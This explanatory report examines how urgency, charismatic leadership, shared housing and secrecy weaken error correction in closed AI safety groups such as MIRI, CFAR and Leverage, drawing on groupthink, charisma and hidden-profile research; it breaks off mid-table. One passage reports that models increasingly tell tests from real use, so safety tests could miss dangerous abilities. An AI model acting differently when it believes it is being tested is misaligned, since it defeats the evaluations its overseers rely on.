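# Closed, High-Stakes Groups in AI Safety: How Urgency, Leaders, Shared Housing and Secrecy Affect Judgment

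## What these groups are and why their judgment matters

AI safety is the field of research on how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including the loss of human control over it. Its early organizations were small nonprofits, many of them in the San Francisco Bay Area. Their members often worked, lived and socialized together, and many believed that humanity's survival might depend on their work. Some of these groups did useful work, while others collapsed, and former members have since described in public what they think went wrong. Their accounts raise the question of what happens to a group's error correction (its ways of finding out that it is wrong and changing course) when its members feel they have little time, follow a gifted leader, share a house and keep their work secret.

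### Why the results are hard to check

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) separates AI safety, the broad effort to prevent harm from AI systems, from alignment, the narrower technical problem of keeping a highly capable system's objectives and behavior compatible with human values, even in the worst conditions. Most AI research tries to show that a system can do something, while alignment research has to show that a system will not do something, even in situations nobody has tried yet. A 99.9% success rate would be good in most AI research, but in alignment the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophe. Aircraft engineers face similar demands, with a design target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, but they can rely on accident statistics and well-understood failure modes. Alignment researchers have neither, and they cannot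 ethically test an AI system by pushing it to the point of disaster.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), explains why alignment research lacks the direct feedback of ordinary AI research. In ordinary AI research, a team trains a model, scores it on a benchmark, adjusts the training and repeats. An alignment team wants to know whether a system will misbehave where it could do real damage, but can't safely test it there. The team relies instead on indirect measures, such as honesty tests, models with deliberately planted flaws and probes of a model's internal workings. Somebody then has to judge how much these measures reveal about how the system would behave in real use, and competent people can disagree about that. Other sciences have recovered from similar misjudgments. Nineteenth-century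 physicists widely believed that light travels through a medium, the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give up the idea. Alignment researchers may not get such a correction in time, since the first clear sign of a mistake could be a misaligned system already in use.

Bowkis and colleagues write mainly about research done by AI agents, but one of their points applies to any close-knit group of people. Researchers who share assumptions, methods and biases tend to make the same mistakes, so their findings are not fully independent. Ten reassuring studies from one such group may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

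Researchers do get some feedback on current AI models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written in November 2025, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said that most current models seemed to him pretty well aligned, and that a person could still read a transcript of a model's work and see whether something was off. He thought the hard part would begin with systems whose work is too complex for people to follow. But tests of current models are also becoming less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warned in February that models more often distinguish a test from real use, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) listed the same problem among the reasons to trust test results less. In October, *Assessing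 the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the research, concluded that existing tests make loss of control only weakly plausible. It attributed this to the immature science of testing and warned against reading the result as a sign of low risk.

A group that expects catastrophe and a group that expects none can both go years before any event shows which is right. Until then, only their own habits and the outsiders they listen to can correct them.

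### The community and its organizations

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, founded the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risk that AI could destroy humanity. From 2006 to 2009 he wrote the Sequences, a long series of essays on how to reason better. According to LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong*, the essays became the basis for a discussion forum, LessWrong, in February 2009. The network around the forum is called the rationalist community. Its members try to improve their own reasoning, and they became concerned about the danger from AI early. The community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the best ways to do good. Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that these circles merged into a single AI safety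 community, which sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

Around 2013 much of this community's activity moved offline. Many core members stopped posting on LessWrong, partly because the Bay Area community was growing. Rationalists had begun to set up group houses. The first, Benton House, aimed to recruit talented young people. In a *New York Times* article reposted as *The rise of Silicon Valley's techno religion* (2025), Cade Metz reports that such houses also appeared in New York and Boston. The circle was small but well connected. Metz writes that in 2010 Yudkowsky introduced the founders of the AI company DeepMind to the investor Peter Thiel, and that Google bought the company for $650 million less than four years later.

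The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) began in 2012 as an offshoot of MIRI and runs workshops on reasoning. Its 2017 impact report, cited on the LessWrong page *The SF Bay Area*, found that moving to the Bay Area because of CFAR was one of the strongest predictors of a participant's "increase in expected impact". By then, community members were already arguing about whether so many people should move to one place.

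Leverage Research started in 2011 and was never an AI safety organization in the narrow sense. It worked mostly on psychology and other social science, but it drew on the same people as AI safety groups and shared their ambition to change the course of the world. Its live-in headquarters in Oakland hosted the first international Effective Altruism summit in 2013. In its own history, Leverage Research (2023) describes an experiment that grew to 45 collaborators, lost coordination among its sub-teams and dissolved in mid-2019, after which the institute reorganized with a narrower mission.

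Meanwhile the work was moving into companies. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how DeepMind and later OpenAI gave people with these concerns more money and computing power than a university could. From about 2022, it reports, both companies tightened control over what staff could publish as they began selling products. Independent nonprofits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research emerged alongside them. Much of the nonprofits' money comes from donors close to effective altruism. The largest is Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), which is also Transformer's main funder. Researchers, funders and company staff are often friends, former colleagues or couples. Many researchers skip peer review because it is slow; Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

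The closed groups are probably now a small part of AI safety. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) recounts the long-standing criticism that the field is ideologically uniform, and adds that the field has since widened to include governance and the safety of whole systems. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominated experts to advise on the report by Bengio and colleagues.

### The four conditions

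Urgency is the belief that little time remains and that failure would be terrible. In AI safety, it varies with timelines, which are people's estimates of how soon AI will match or exceed human abilities. Mike Blume, who lived at Benton House, told Ozy Brennan in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025) that on tired mornings he would think that the "lightcone" (rationalist jargon for the entire future of the observable universe) depended on his getting up and learning to program.

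Charismatic leadership is authority that rests on followers' belief in a leader's exceptional gifts rather than on office or rules. According to *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, many members thought Leverage's leader, Geoff Anders, was one of the best "theorists" in the world, and his prowess was a central theme of the group. Leverage's own history instead describes a largely decentralized collaboration in which people designed their own projects or joined someone else's, and Brennan's interviewees said that no single person was to blame for what went wrong there.

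Shared housing means that members live together, often in the building where they work. Jeff Kaufman, who knew several of the people who started Leverage, recalls in *Research deprioritizing external communication* that in the early years members lived and worked in a series of shared houses, first in Brooklyn and later in Oakland. High Bay Area rents can be an innocent reason for such an arrangement.

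Secrecy about the work means any rule or custom that stops members from telling outsiders, or each other, what they are working on. The strict form is compartmentalization, where members may know only about their own part. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, writes in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that she and her colleagues were told not to ask about each other's projects. The reasoning was that a question might force someone to reveal that a secret project existed, and that an executive would put people with similar projects in touch instead. Groups like MIRI usually justify such rules by pointing to information hazards, which are true information whose spread could cause harm, and companies also have trade secrets to protect.

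All four vary in degree, and a group can have one without the others. Benton House had urgency and shared housing, and Brennan counts it among the groups that turned out basically functional. A safety team at a large company has secrecy and often urgency, but no shared housing.

### What counts as good judgment

Confidence is a poor measure of good judgment. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came from rival schools of thought about expert intuition, but in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) they agreed that intuition deserves trust when the environment is predictable and the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. They also agreed that a person's own sense of being right is not a reliable sign of accuracy. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise tie expertise to immediate, accurate feedback. People working on the central question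 of AI safety get little such feedback, so seniority and a reputation for brilliance are weaker evidence of good judgment in this field than in, say, surgery.

It makes more sense to judge these groups by what an outsider can observe, such as whether their forecasts come true, whether they notice and correct their errors, whether their work survives outside review, and whether members can disagree or leave without losing everything.

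On the first count, Brennan credits rationalists with being right early about COVID-19 and being among the first to warn about AI. On the second, CFAR is a fair example. Brennan says the center tried most new techniques on outside volunteers, for about an hour each, and dropped those that did not seem to leave people happier or better off.

Outside review looks scarce across the field. In a pilot study, Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside attempt to refute its central claim. With only ten papers and one coder, the true share of papers citing such review could be as high as 28%, which would still be low. Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations.

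Freedom to disagree or leave is a safeguard rather than a track record. People who can speak freely can still all be wrong, but they have a better chance of finding out, provided the freedom is real. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many former members of troubled groups, told Brennan that two people can come out of the same organization with very different experiences, and that a major difference is whether they felt secure enough to push back or leave.

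A group can have poor judgment without harming its members. Brennan knows of small groups with very strange beliefs that seem to have done no damage beyond "bad takes". Taylor, by contrast, counts work she did at MIRI among her best research, in the same essay where she links a severe mental health crisis to conditions in and around the organization. Others dispute parts of her account, but a group can produce good research while its members suffer.

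### Why "high-demand group"

Former members and journalists often use the word "cult". Using it condemns a group before anyone has looked at the facts, and tends to start an argument about definitions. Brennan avoids that argument by calling the troubled groups "dysfunctional". Taylor objects that "cult" makes Leverage sound much worse than a normal company could be, although she thinks ordinary corporations often do serious psychological harm too. She writes of "high-demand ideological communities" and thinks the specifics matter more than the category.

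A high-demand group asks its members for unusual amounts of time, loyalty, money or privacy. An observer can check for each of these demands, and the term applies whether or not the demands caused harm. It covers Leverage, Benton House and many startups. Calling the groups "dysfunctional" would have excluded Benton House and prevented a comparison between groups that asked a lot of their members but ended differently.

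### What the evidence can and cannot show

Theories of group behavior, such as Irving Janis's idea of groupthink, suggest which mechanisms to look for, and laboratory experiments can test some of them. By randomly assigning people to hurried and unhurried groups, an experimenter can tell whether hurry changed the results. But the participants are usually strangers who spend only about an hour together. Researchers who study communes and sects can follow real groups for years, but cannot randomly assign people to join them. Official inquiries into disasters can obtain documents and testimony that journalists could not, but the investigators already know the outcome, which makes warnings look clearer than they did at the time.

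The evidence closer to AI safety is more personal. Former members know what daily life was like, but they also have grievances, loyalties and fallible memories. Brennan spoke to ten people associated with various groups and discloses that they included exes and a family friend. These ties helped Brennan get access and may also have biased the result. Court records contain sworn statements, but only on points relevant to the case. Company records show what the rules were, but much less about whether anyone felt able to use them. Surveys can reach people who would never write an essay about their experience, provided they answer. Direct tests of remedies would be the most useful evidence for anyone running such a group.

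Stories of failed groups cannot by themselves show what caused the failures, however many stories there are. Suppose that 100 groups work on AI risk, that 80 of them share a house, and that one in ten fails whether or not its members live together. Eight of the ten failed groups will then have shared a house. A reader who knows only about the failures may blame the housing, even though it made no difference. Judging the effect of housing also requires information about the 72 groups that shared a house and did not fail, which few people write about.

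Even a proper comparison would leave rival explanations. Most of Brennan's interviewees thought the beliefs themselves did the damage and isolation only made it worse. Brennan also noticed that groups with a practical goal in the outside world fared better than groups that spent their days analyzing one another. Troubled people may be more likely to join demanding groups. Isolation can also be an effect of a group's bad reputation rather than its cause. Brennan reports that people from Leverage went to fewer parties because they kept having to defend the group to other guests.

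## Theories of how a closed group stops correcting its errors

A group can judge better than any of its members if they make different mistakes. Suppose nine researchers vote on whether a plan will work, and each is right 70% of the time. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time, because five or more of them are seldom wrong together.

Suppose that two of the nine copy the leader, who then controls three votes. When the leader is right, at least two of the other six need to be right, which happens 99% of the time. When the leader is wrong, at least five of the six need to be right, which happens 42% of the time. Overall, the majority is right about 82% of the time. If four members copy the leader, the leader's side always wins with five votes, so the group is right 70% of the time, the same as the leader alone.

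The group also looks more certain as its judgment gets worse. When nine members vote independently, about 47% of votes split 7–2 or wider, and the majority in those votes is right 99% of the time. When four members copy the leader, about 75% of votes split that widely, but the majority is right in only 86% of them. A member who doesn't know about the copying will trust these large majorities too much.

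Deferring to a leader can make sense if the leader is right much more often than everyone else. In this example, with eight independent colleagues who are each right 70% of the time, the leader would have to be right more than about 93% of the time for obeying to beat voting. Real colleagues are never fully independent, even when nobody copies anyone, because of the shared assumptions that Bowkis et al. described.

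### How agreement crowds out doubt

The psychologist Irving Janis wanted to know how President Kennedy's able advisers could have approved the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, in which CIA-backed Cuban exiles failed to overthrow Fidel Castro. In *Groupthink*, he blamed the way the advisers worked together. He used the term "groupthink" for what happens when members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically.

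Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, list the conditions that Janis thought made groupthink likely. The group is close-knit and cut off from experts, it does not usually search widely for information, and its leader pushes a preferred answer. Its members are under heavy stress, have little confidence, and see little hope of finding a better option than the leader's.

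The process starts when people who share responsibility for a serious decision hear of a setback and become uneasy about whether the decision was wise, or even moral. They reassure each other by dwelling on what they agree about, and objections become unpleasant because they bring the unease back. Janis thought the pressure not to object came mostly from inside each member. In many groups, people keep quiet because they fear punishment, and the fear fades as they feel more accepted. In groupthink, acceptance makes the problem worse, because members who are fond of the group want to believe that its plan is sound.

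Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable, explain away warnings, take the group's morality for granted and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They put pressure on anyone who voices doubt, keep quiet about their own doubts and take silence for agreement. Some act as "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information away from the leader and the rest of the group.

Several of these appeared before the Bay of Pigs invasion. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, a White House adviser, sent Kennedy a memo against it but said little in meetings. At the most important meeting, Kennedy asked the members one by one for their votes but skipped Schlesinger, whose misgivings he knew about. The president's brother Robert took Schlesinger aside at a party and told him to stop pushing his objections. Secretary of State Dean Rusk never told the group that three officials outside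 it had learned of the plan and objected strongly. The advisers thought they had a consensus, although even Kennedy, Rusk and the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had very different assumptions about the plan.

Janis expected such a group to make six kinds of mistake:

- It considers only a few options, often two.
- It does not reconsider its favorite when new risks come to light.
- It does not ask whether a rejected option could be made to work.
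- It does not consult the experts in its own organization.
- It takes an interest mainly in facts that support its choice.
- It makes no plans for setbacks.

Kennedy changed the group's procedures afterwards, and almost the same people handled the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 well. This suggests that procedure mattered more than talent, but it is a single comparison, and the advisers had also just had a humiliating failure.

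The model is hard to test because Janis left it unclear how many of the conditions have to be present. Turner and Pratkanis describe three readings: groupthink requires all the conditions (the strict reading), it gets worse with each condition added (the additive reading), or the effect depends on which conditions a group faces. They found no published evidence for the first two readings or for the whole chain from conditions to symptoms to bad decisions. Laboratory experiments have supported only parts of it. Janis himself wrote, in a passage quoted in The Psychologist, that practically all the symptoms have to be present, along with the conditions and the faulty decision-making, for a case to count as groupthink. Critics quoted on a McGraw Hill textbook page complained that a theory should not be "a grab-bag of phenomena" that happened to occur together in six cases. The separate links,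 such as the one from a leader's stated preference to a narrower discussion, are probably more useful than the full model.

### Why followers defer to a gifted leader

The advisers Janis studied served a president, whose authority was based on rules. Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, contrasted this kind of authority with authority based on tradition or charisma. Charisma depends on what followers believe, so Weber set aside whether they were right and put celebrated heroes and prophets in the same category as a man he thought might have been a swindler.

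Followers first see some sign that the leader has exceptional gifts, then come to feel that they have a duty to recognize them. A person who holds back therefore seems to be failing in that duty, not just unconvinced. A doubter also has no procedure to use, because in the pure case there are no formal rules, fixed areas of responsibility or careers. The leader calls people to serve and decides each case afresh. A disciple can't object, as an employee could to a manager, that a decision belongs to another department or needs a second signature.

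Weber did describe one way such a group corrects itself. A leader who goes without success for long, especially one whose followers do not benefit, will probably lose authority. This happens quickly to a war leader who keeps losing battles, but the check works badly when results will not be visible for decades, as with a prediction about the arrival of dangerous AI. In the meantime, followers may accept other signs in place of success, such as brilliance in argument.

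### How outside views lose their force

Followers who hear other opinions every day might still notice that something is wrong. The sociologist Lewis Coser studied organizations that keep members away from such opinions. *Gierige Institutionen* (Coser, 2015), the German edition of his 1974 book *Greedy Institutions*, starts from the fact that groups compete for people's limited time and emotional energy. Most people in a modern society belong to several circles, such as a family, an employer and a church, and none of these can claim all of their loyalty. A greedy institution tries to claim all of it by pressing members to weaken their other ties, or never form them, until their whole identity depends on their place in the group.

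Coser distinguished greedy institutions from what the sociologist Erving Goffman called "total institutions", such as prisons and barracks, which physically separate people from the world. Greedy institutions rely mainly on voluntary compliance and social distance. For example, a celibate priest talks to parishioners all day but has no family to compete with the Church. In *Contemporary Greedy Institutions*, Egger de Campo (2013) also applies the idea to management consultants and live-in carers, and notes that members get exclusive benefits in return for their loyalty.

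Coser was explaining loyalty, so the consequences for judgment are an inference from his account. A member with an outside job and old friends has people who may say that a plan sounds odd, and has somewhere to go after a quarrel. A member whose landlord, employer and friends all belong to the group risks losing all of them over one disagreement. Shared housing could have this effect even if nobody intended it. Few groups are completely greedy, and Coser argued in *Sects*, a reply to critics of an earlier essay, that a pure type never fully explains a real case but can serve as a standard for comparison.

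The sociologist Janja Lalich asked how sensible people can end up doing things that look insane from outside. *Using the Bounded Choice Model as an Analytical Tool* (Lalich, 2004) describes four parts of a high-demand group that reinforce one another: a bond with a charismatic leader, a belief system that explains everything and offers a path to salvation, explicit rules, and the informal influence of other members. She calls the result a self-sealing system, in which members interpret any evidence against the group's beliefs as consistent with those beliefs. Members still make choices, but they consider only the options that the beliefs allow, and eventually they cannot imagine life outside the group. Lalich calls this "bounded choice", drawing partly on the economist Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which holds that people reason sensibly with limited information and attention.

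Her example is Heaven's Gate, a religious group whose leader, Marshall Applewhite, died by suicide with 38 followers in 1997. In the 1970s the group taught that a spaceship would soon collect its members and that they would escape death. No spaceship arrived, and over the next two decades the members came to see their bodies as mere "vehicles" that they might have to leave behind. By the end, they regarded suicide as the way to board the ship. Applewhite and his co-founder, Bonnie Nettles, often made clear what they wanted followers to decide and then told them to decide for themselves.

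Contact with critics does little to correct a group whose members have already decided what criticism means. This group also heard from outsiders when its members posted their message on the internet in the 1990s. The reception was poor, and Lalich thinks this added to their frustration and contributed to the decision to leave.

Lalich built the theory from two groups, and the one described here ended in mass death, so it may fit milder groups badly. It may also be impossible to disprove if researchers treat staying as evidence of bounded choice and leaving as evidence that a member was never fully committed. To test it, a researcher would have to rate each member's commitment before learning who left.

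### How costly demands change who stays

The theories so far explain how members' minds change, but the economist Laurence Iannaccone showed that a group can become more committed even if nobody's mind changes. *Sacrifice and stigma* (1992) treats a religious group as a club whose members get more out of it when the others take part more. For example, singing in a full, enthusiastic choir is better than singing in a half-empty one. Such a club attracts free-riders, who enjoy the choir but seldom come to practice, and it is often hard to measure how much each person contributes.

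A strange or burdensome rule, such as one that requires odd clothing or forbids common pleasures, can solve this problem. People who care little about the group decide that membership isn't worth the trouble and leave. Those who stay find outside activities harder or less rewarding, so they put more into the group. Rational members may therefore be better off with a rule that looks pointless. Iannaccone applied the model to communes, political parties and work groups as well as churches.

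The effect on judgment depends on who leaves. Suppose a group has ten members, six of whom work 40 hours a week for it and four of whom work 10, for an average of 28 hours. If a new demand drives out the four part-timers, the average rises to 40. If four of the original ten doubted the group's plan, and three of those doubters were part-timers, the share of doubters falls from 40% to 17%, though nobody has pressured or persuaded anyone. A newcomer would meet six hard-working people, five of whom believe in the plan, and might well take their agreement as evidence for the plan.

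This last step goes beyond Iannaccone's model, and it holds only if doubters tend to be less committed, though sometimes the hardest worker has the most serious doubts. Heaven's Gate may fit the usual pattern. According to Lalich, half or more of the followers left in 1976 when the leaders introduced strict rules, and as the skeptics drifted away, the pressure to conform worked better on those who remained.

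Iannaccone and his co-authors (Oxford University Press, 2013) acknowledge rival explanations for groups that demand sacrifice. Members say they follow time-honored traditions or hidden truths, critics suspect indoctrination or coercion, and others think the members simply have unusual tastes. The researchers designed a laboratory experiment without ideology or intense social life to test whether demanding sacrifice would still deter free-riders, and free-riders did tend to avoid the groups that demanded it.

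### What urgency and secrecy add

Urgency can make almost any demand look reasonable. Suppose a member believes that the group has a 1% chance of saving all 8 billion people alive. That is 80 million expected lives, which outweighs any loss to the member, whether of a weekend or a career. Nobody has tested the 1% figure, but the conclusion barely depends on it, because even a one-in-a-million chance would give 8,000 expected lives.

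The multiplication is correct, but members can easily mistake the value of the whole project for the value of their next bit of work. The 80 million applies to the project, while the value of working through a weekend depends on how much that weekend changes the chance of success. An exhausted researcher might even lower it. The group could also do harm. If it has a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 1.1% chance of causing one that would not otherwise have happened, the expected result is 8 million lives lost.

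The same arithmetic also supports checking the group's work. A review that raised the chance of success from 1% to 1.01% would be worth 800,000 expected lives. Urgency damages judgment when members treat the enormous stakes as a reason for every sacrifice but forget them when somebody asks for time to look for mistakes.

Secrecy reduces the number of people who could notice a group's errors. Outsiders cannot criticize work they have never seen, and under strict compartmentalization most insiders cannot either. A rule against discussing the work with outsiders also prevents casual conversations in which a friend might ask an awkward question.

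Secrecy also lets anyone with access to secrets end an argument by saying, "I have private evidence." Suppose the known facts give a plan a 30% chance of being sound, and the leader says that secret evidence supports it. If the leader would say this about 90% of sound plans and, through honest misreading, about 60% of unsound ones, a listener should raise the estimate to only about 39%. If outside checks had trained the leader to make the mistaken claim about just 10% of unsound plans, the estimate should rise to about 79%. In a secretive group nobody checks these claims, so nobody can find out how reliable the leader is.

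### The case for closed groups

Members of a closed group who share a goal and a vocabulary don't have to justify their basic assumptions at every meeting, so they can spend years on a problem that outsiders consider silly. Loyalty keeps them going through setbacks that would break up a looser group. Janis accepted that such morale helps people keep acting, and thought a group with clear roles and a tradition of critical inquiry could probably make better decisions than any individual.

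New ideas that later prove right often begin with few supporters, and many would be abandoned early if they had to win over a majority first. Separate groups can keep such ideas going, as the small rationalist community did with its early concern about AI, when few researchers shared it. They can also keep a whole field from making the same mistake. Suppose the most popular approach to a problem has a 30% chance of working. If ten groups all pursue it, the chance of success is still 30%. If each group instead pursues a different, unpopular idea with an independent 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 65%. Isolation can therefore make groups more independent of each other, even when it makes the members of each group less independent. The benefit depends on someone eventually being able to tell which idea worked, so the groups have to share their results at some point.

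Some secrets also should be kept. A researcher who finds an easier way to make a virus more contagious should not publish it to get useful comments, and a safety researcher may find a method that would mainly help others build dangerous AI faster. Publication can't be undone, and when many people have access to a secret, the least cautious of them can decide for everyone to release it. A group that suspects an information hazard but doesn't yet know how serious it is therefore has good reason to wait.

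A group can also judge well in secret and under pressure. In the first week of the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers met in secret under a powerful leader and the threat of nuclear war, and Janis admired their decisions. He recommended that members discuss plans with trusted colleagues bound by the same security rules, and that separate teams work on the same question under different leaders. He admitted that outside teams could increase the risk of leaks and that long debates are harmful in a crisis. A group can accept some risk of leaks and let a few independent people examine its secrets while still keeping them from the public. A group is much harder to defend if its leader chooses every reviewer or allows no review.

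### What would count against each theory

These theories are useful only if some evidence could show them wrong. Coser and Iannaccone wrote mainly about loyalty and effort, so the predictions in their rows about doubt extend what they said.

| Theory | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Janis: groupthink | Close-knit groups under stress consider fewer options and decide worse, especially if the leader states a preference early | Closeness and stress make no difference, or groups with the symptoms decide as well as others |
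| Weber: charisma | Followers treat doubt as a failure of duty, but desert a leader who fails for long | Followers stay loyal through long and obvious failure |
| Coser: greedy institutions | Members with few outside ties question the group least, even when they are free to come and go | Members with outside jobs and friends defer just as much |
| Lalich: bounded choice | Committed members sincerely explain failures in terms of the group's beliefs | Most members had privately stopped believing and stayed out of fear or need |
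| Iannaccone: club model | When demands rise, the half-hearted and doubtful leave and the rest contribute more | Those who leave were as committed and as convinced as those who stay |

Heaven's Gate is hard to reconcile with Weber's claim that charismatic leaders lose their authority when they keep failing their followers. Applewhite's followers waited more than twenty years for a spaceship, and the most committed stayed to the end. Weber's claim could still hold if they did not see this as failure, but then a researcher needs some way to tell in advance what followers will count as failure.

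A unanimous meeting could mean that the group changed the minds of members who arrived with doubts, as Janis's theory suggests, or that its demands drove out the doubters and left only people who never had doubts, as Iannaccone's suggests. Records of what people believed when they joined, and interviews with those who left, could show which happened. The answer affects how to fix the group, since asking for objections in a meeting achieves little if everyone who had one has already left.

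A secret ballot would help to distinguish Janis's account from Lalich's. It should reveal doubts that members keep to themselves in meetings, as Schlesinger did, but not doubts they have never allowed themselves to form. Even a unanimous secret ballot could therefore come from a group that has stopped checking its beliefs.

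## Laboratory experiments on dissent, leaders and time pressure

Experiments can test whether people who agree aloud also agree in private. The psychologist Solomon Asch did this in the 1950s with a task that almost nobody fails alone. He showed a group a line and asked each person in turn which of three other lines had the same length. All but one of the group were confederates, secretly working for Asch, and on certain trials they all gave the same wrong answer. The real participant answered next to last.

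Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, report that Asch's 123 participants gave wrong answers in 36.8% of the rigged trials. Errors became much rarer when Asch let participants write their answers privately, which indicates that many had seen the right line but named a wrong one aloud. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 critique of how psychologists present their findings, objects to the common portrayal of these results as evidence of human weakness. It notes that although about 75% of participants conformed at least once, roughly 68% of answers on the rigged trials were independent.

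In a 1955 article, Asch reported that giving participants one ally who answered correctly cut their errors to about a quarter of the former level. Even a dissenter who was wrong helped, as participants made errors only 9% of the time when the dissenter chose a line that was further off than the majority's. Errors rose sharply again when an ally joined the majority halfway through, but participants kept some of their independence when the ally left the room with an excuse. When a closed group loses its one open doubter, the other members may therefore become less willing to disagree, especially if the doubter publicly recants.

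Replications have mostly agreed with Asch. Franzen and Mader cite an analysis of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25%. They ran their own replication in 2021 with 210 participants at the University of Bern, each seated among five confederates. The error rate was 33% and fell to 25% when they paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer.

They also asked the participants five political questions. When the confederates all said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants said so too, compared with 29% when the confederates all said no. The gap averaged 38 percentage points across the five questions. These questions are closer to arguments about AI risk than the line task is, because nobody can settle them by measuring. They were mild, though, and some participants may never have thought about them. Intelligence and self-esteem had no clear relation to conformity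 on the line task, so recruiting clever, self-assured people may not protect a group.

Franzen and Mader describe a 1996 experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues, in which 90 people answered eyewitness questions alongside two confederates who gave wrong answers. Some stood to win $20 if they were among the most accurate. The prize halved conformity, to 15%, on easy questions but increased it on hard ones. A person who badly wants to be right but can't tell which answer is right has a good reason to look at what others think. The experiment was small and other studies of payment have had conflicting results, but it suggests that high stakes could make people defer more on questions where the group has the least evidence.

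### Facts that nobody mentions

A group can also go wrong without anyone feeling pressure. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, give an example in which three people choose between options A and B. There are eleven equally convincing facts, seven in favor of A and four in favor of B, and the members know the following ones:

| Member | Facts for A | Facts for B |
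|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Y | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Z | 1, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Each member knows three facts for A and four for B, so all three arrive preferring B. If they told each other everything, they would find that A is better, with seven facts in its favor to B's four. Psychologists call such a task a hidden profile, because members can find the best answer only by pooling facts that each of them alone knows.

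Facts that everyone already knows come up more often in discussion because more people can mention them. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact known to all three comes up 66% of the time and a fact known to one comes up 30% of the time. On average, the group then hears roughly 2.6 facts for B and 2.5 for A, even though A has nearly twice as many. The members also start out supporting B, and people tend to bring up facts that support their own side, so the discussion favors B even more.

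Stasser and Titus had students at Miami University meet in groups of four to choose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. One candidate had eight good points and the other two had four each. In 18 groups, every member read everything, and 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. In 38 others, each member read only two of the eight good points, although the group together had all of them, and only 18% of the groups chose the best candidate.

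In the condition that steered everyone toward the same inferior candidate, the share of members who preferred that candidate rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% afterwards, even though the experimenters had warned everyone that other members might have different information. After the discussion, members remembered more of the winning candidate's good points than before, but they had all read most of those points at the start.

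The result has held up well. A meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) pooled 65 hidden-profile studies. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* summarizes the meta-analysis as finding that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were divided among members than when everyone had all of them. Larger groups talked for longer and spent a greater share of the time on what everyone knew.

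Paying people did not solve the problem either. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) paid participants for finding the best candidate, but their groups still did so less often than they would have by guessing. Experience may not be enough. In *Quality of group decisions by board members*, Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021) gave a hidden profile to 141 board members of Dutch nonprofits, and few of the groups found the best option. *Zoom and its Discontents*, an article on group decisions in pediatric cardiology, cites evidence that clinical teams misdiagnose more often when the important facts of a case are divided among their members.

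Sharing every fact may not help once people have formed a preference. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt tested participants individually. Each participant studied a partial set of facts and then read a transcript of a discussion in which the speakers shared everything. Participants whose first set of facts had pointed to a different answer still hardly ever found the best one, because they judged the new facts in light of the preference they had already formed. A group member who hears the leader's conclusion before seeing the evidence could be biased in the same way.

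Sharing facts is still worthwhile. *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups and found that teams that shared more information performed better. Part of the link may exist because teams that are doing well find it easier to talk.

### Disagreement helps even when everyone is wrong

In Stasser and Titus's experiment, 12% of the groups split between two inferior candidates chose the best candidate, compared with 24% of the groups steered toward one favorite. Stasser and Titus had expected the split groups to do better. But they had split the groups only indirectly, by giving members different facts, and members did not always form the preferences that their facts were meant to produce.

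Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, fixed this by first asking people for their opinions and then using the answers to form groups. Students in Munich played a committee hiring an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But each participant received only some of these facts, which usually made the best candidate look worst. The analysis covered 135 groups of three.

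| Members' views before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best pilot |
|---|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 | 100% |

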